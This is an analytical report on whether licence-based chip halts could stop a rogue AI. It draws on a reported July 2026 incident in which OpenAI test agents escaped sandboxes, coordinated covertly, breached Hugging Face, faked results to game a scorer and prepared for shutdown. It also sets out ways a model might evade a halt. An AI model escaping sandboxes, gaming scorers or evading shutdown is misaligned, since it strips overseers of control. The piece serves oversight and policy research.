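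If the weights have reached rented or stolen accelerators, halting only the developer's chips would not stop the copies running there. The authority would have to identify those other chips or halt all licensed ones. Even a complete halt would leave the weights on disk, so the copies could start again when licences resumed unless the authority had used the pause to find and delete them. Deleting every copy is probably impossible for an open-weight model, which anyone may have downloaded.

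A model on unlicensed hardware would keep running. How serious this is depends on how much hardware a copy needs.

### Why running a model takes less hardware than training it

Kimi K2 Thinking is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2025. It has about a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion of them for each token, the word or part of a word that a model writes in one step. Moonshot trained the underlying model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens.

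By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, and generating text with it takes two. Training Kimi K2 therefore took roughly 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24, operations. One H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need nearly 240 years to do this, so finishing in three months would take almost 1,000 chips. With the same number of operations, the finished model could generate about 46 trillion tokens.

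Training also takes more memory than running the finished model. Besides the weights, the chips have to store the corrections to them and running averages of past corrections. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes for a trillion weights, which would fill the memory of 200 H100s. Running the finished model takes only the weights and some working space. Moonshot stores most of Kimi K2 Thinking's weights in four bits, or half a byte, each, so the whole model takes up about 600 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes between them, just enough for one copy.

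Other hardware can hold the model too, but runs it more slowly. For each token, the machine has to read about 16 gigabytes of active weights from memory, so the speed of its memory sets an upper limit on how fast it can write:

maximum tokens per second = gigabytes read per second ÷ 16

| Hardware for one copy | Gigabytes read per second | Maximum tokens per second | Least time to write a million tokens |
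|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 26,800 | 1,675 | 10 minutes |
| Twenty RTX 5090 gaming cards, working in turn | 1,790 | 112 | 2.5 hours |
| Server with an ordinary processor and 768 gigabytes of memory | 460 | 29 | 10 hours |
| Desktop computer reading the weights from a fast drive | 7 | 0.4 | 26 days |

These limits assume the hardware's rated speeds. Real speeds would be lower, often by half or more. A desktop computer would be far too slow for most attacks, but a server with no accelerator could still generate text faster than a person types, and many companies own such servers. Smaller models need much less hardware. At four bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights would occupy 15 gigabytes and fit on one gaming card.

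Accelerators have another advantage in that they can process several agents' tokens together. Suppose an eight-chip server can run 50 agents at once on a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking. Running 700 agents, about as many as took part in the Hugging Face attack, would then take 14 servers, or 112 chips. OpenAI has not published the size of its model, and the number of agents per server might be quite different. Still, an attack on this scale would probably need hundreds of chips at most, while there could be millions of accelerators without a licence check.

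### Whether a model could get hardware by itself

A person with ordinary technical skill could set up a stolen model on unlicensed hardware. A model acting alone would have to obtain computing power, copy its weights there, start the copy and keep it running. Researchers call this self-replication.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on the separate skills needed for self-replication. In controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI cautioned that success in these simplified tests does not mean that a model could replicate itself under real conditions. RepliBench, an earlier set of AISI tests, showed in April 2025 that models could rent computing power from cloud companies and copy weights out of lightly protected systems, but struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set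 up copies that would keep running.

Pass rates on separate skills are hard to convert into a chance of successful replication, because replication requires all of the skills in sequence. If replication took five independent steps and a model completed each one 60 per cent of the time, about 8 per cent of attempts would succeed. But a model that can retry failed steps, or run hundreds of attempts at once, needs only one attempt to succeed. The tests also predate the strongest current models.

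The July incident provides some evidence from real networks. OpenAI's agents reached the internet against their developer's wishes, gained control of a machine that another company was renting from a cloud provider and used it as a base for days. These are some of the skills that self-replication requires. OpenAI's report describes no attempt to copy the models' weights or run them elsewhere. But the agents were trying to pass a test and didn't need more copies, so the lack of an attempt is weak evidence that they were unable to replicate.

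PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* reports METR's judgement that, if models did replicate, authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters run by rogue agents. METR nevertheless gave a specific test for this threat lower priority than tests of general abilities such as working independently and adapting to obstacles. If METR is right about hidden clusters, a licence check would be valuable because it stops chips without anyone having to find them. However, agents planning to hide would have good reason to choose chips without the check.

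### Other ways to stop a model that has spread

RAND has examined more extreme measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. It leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres.

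One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, producing electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Buildings might shield the computers inside, and the pulses could wreck power grids. Other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

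Shutting down the internet would be difficult because traffic can take many alternative routes. The United States might have some influence over the domain name system, since nine of its twelve root server operators are headquartered there. Most lookups of website names would probably fail after about a day without the root servers, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer pointed out that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to eradicate it without using the internet.

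The last option is to release specialised AI programs, either to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to find and delete it. Vermeer considered these programs speculative and warned that people might lose control of them too. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to work reliably against an AI that had spread worldwide.

A chip halt would do much less damage than nuclear explosions and, unlike an internet shutdown, would stop the model's calculations on the chips it disabled. Adding an internet shutdown would make it harder for the model to copy itself to unlicensed hardware, but would also cut off online licence renewals. To keep network defenders and hospitals running, the authority would then have to deliver their licences by hand or over a separate network.

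### The Hugging Face attack as a timing test

The July 2026 attack shows how long it can take to discover that a halt is needed. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them with reduced safeguards in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep agents off the internet, and most of the agents were supposed to work alone. The models ran under OpenAI's control throughout, so this was mainly a case of models misbehaving on their developer's own systems.

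The agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared software server, and later used the server to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They wanted to trick the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

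OpenAI's timeline, in Coordinated Universal Time, gives the main events:

- 11 July, 04:38: a Hugging Face server disclosed confidential information to the agents.
- 11 July, 16:07: the agents ran a command of their own on a Hugging Face server. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.
- 13 July: the attack ended. METR's records support Hugging Face's account that it cut off the agents' access that day.
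- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- 19 July, 12:03: an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network led staff to investigate.
- 20 July: OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's own reconstruction starts on 9 July, when the agents were escaping from the sandbox (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over the five days, of which 7,677 took place on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The attack was therefore busiest on the day of the first breach.

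OpenAI identified its agents about nine days after that breach and a week after the attack ended, so even an instant halt on 20 July would have been too late to protect Hugging Face. The table shows when licences of different lengths would have stopped the last of OpenAI's chips, and how early someone would have had to order the halt for it to finish before the breach.

| Licences | All chips stopped, if ordered on 20 July | Latest order to finish before the breach |
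|---|---|---|
| Daily, none in reserve | 21 July | 10 July |
| Daily, three in reserve | 24 July | 7 July |
| Weekly, none in reserve | 27 July | 4 July |
| Weekly, three in reserve | 17 August | 13 June |

Shorter licences save a great deal of time but can't make up for slow detection. With daily licences and no reserve, the halt would have taken one day, far less than the nine days before discovery. If the licences had been weekly, with three in reserve, the halt would have taken three times as long as the discovery.

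The delay arose partly because it was hard to link the attack to its source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify whose agents were responsible, because the company did not know, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data was affected. The companies made the connection three days later, when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials. An authority that collected evidence from both companies might have made the connection sooner.

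The lag is close to the one RAND wrote into an exercise about a global cyberattack. Participants played senior officials advising the US president. About one game week after the attack, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reported that participants saw proper attribution as a key need in shaping an international response.

### Earlier warnings, and OpenAI's new monitoring

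OpenAI had evidence of trouble weeks before 20 July but missed several signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the board again, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the software server.

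OpenAI took the server offline that day, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages and reach the internet. The leaders handling the incident had not understood the importance of the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

If someone had ordered a halt on 5 July, it could have finished before the breach with daily licences, even with three in reserve. With weekly licences and no reserve, the last chips would have stopped on 12 July, the day after the breach. But OpenAI could have ended the tests within hours on 27 June or 5 July without any special hardware, and staff did not see a strong enough reason to do so. To order a halt in time, the licensing authority would have needed to know about the warnings and take them more seriously than OpenAI did.

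OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to more of its research. It says the new system would have detected the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. With daily licences and no reserve, an authority alerted at the same time could have completed a halt just in time, but with weekly licences instead, only about a seventh of the chips would have stopped after one day. OpenAI's own staff could act much faster. Under its new rules, they should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

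The claim is OpenAI's own assessment, made when it already knew the details of the incident, and METR did not set out to check it. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June. The new 30-minute rule addresses that problem by making a pause the default when staff are unsure.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had faked some results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though only in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use different records. METR also found that the faked results were meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not people, and that the agents often wrote about this openly in their reasoning, so a model that concealed its plans could be harder to catch.

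OpenAI staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents took full control of a group of machines in OpenAI's research network and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If an authority had ordered a halt at the time of the alert, daily licences with no reserve would have stopped only 23 per cent of the chips by 17:37.

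### What the agents left behind

A halt would also have left much of the damage to repair. On 11 July, an agent installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. The program did not need an accelerator, so it could have kept checking after a chip halt. It would have received no new instructions from the halted agents, but could still have carried out any already waiting. METR also found programs that agents had set up to send information to the message board after the agents stopped running. Some access tokens the agents had obtained were valid for a year.

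On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found a stored signing key and related code from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access to the software server. Halting only the first model would not have prevented this.

To clean up, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and started rebuilding a whole group of machines. Hugging Face had to replace its stolen credentials. Halting chips would not complete any of these tasks, and could slow them down by stopping AI tools that the staff were using.

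Some harm can't be repaired. The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and a halt can't retrieve a file that someone has already copied. Malicious software can also keep spreading between ordinary computers after the model that wrote it has stopped.

### What a partial halt could still achieve

A halt that missed some copies of a rogue model could still reduce the total number running. Suppose the model is running on 80,000 licensed chips and 800 unlicensed ones, with eight chips to a copy. A halt would cut it from 10,100 copies to 100. The remaining copies could attack fewer targets at once and would have less computing power to try different methods. They would also find it harder to replace losses, because they could not use the licensed chips while the halt lasted.

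The halt would also slow a model that had to move from accelerators to ordinary processors. In July, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines, and Hugging Face shut them out about two days after the first breach. At a tenth of the speed, the same progress would have taken more than five days, if the models spent most of that time generating text. Hugging Face might then have stopped them at a much earlier stage of the attack, but slower activity can be harder to notice.

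A halt would disrupt training most. A model spread across a few hundred unlicensed chips and ordinary servers could keep working, but would struggle to train a stronger successor. Defenders could therefore study the model while its abilities improved slowly, if at all. This advantage would weaken if the model had access to a large unlicensed data centre, or if a stronger open-weight model came out during the halt.

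The July attack is a rough example of a partial stop. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face's count of actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day and 1,130 on 13 July. Losing the coordinators probably contributed to the drop, but METR also thought the agents had found little that would help them trick the scorer. The remaining agents continued the attack and copied private source code on 13 July.

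The strongest reason to doubt that a halt would work is that a capable model might prepare for one. It could copy its weights to unlicensed hardware in minutes, leave instructions for other agents or attack the licensing service. The agents in July made some preparations for being cut off. They built programs to warn each other when sandboxes were resetting, and the agent that started the main message board named a successor, which then directed hundreds of others. Their goal was to trick a scorer, so this isn't evidence that they wanted to survive, but similar preparations would help a model that did want to survive.

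Licences that expire would warn a model already at large that a halt had begun. If each chip held three days of spare licences, software in the data centre could detect the first missed renewal three days before any chip stopped, and a model that controlled that software would have those three days to move. The authority could try to hide the halt by continuing to answer requests with licences that the chips would reject, but a capable model could probably detect this by checking the signatures, since the public key is not secret. An off command would give no warning to a model on connected chips, but the model might block the command if it already controlled the network.
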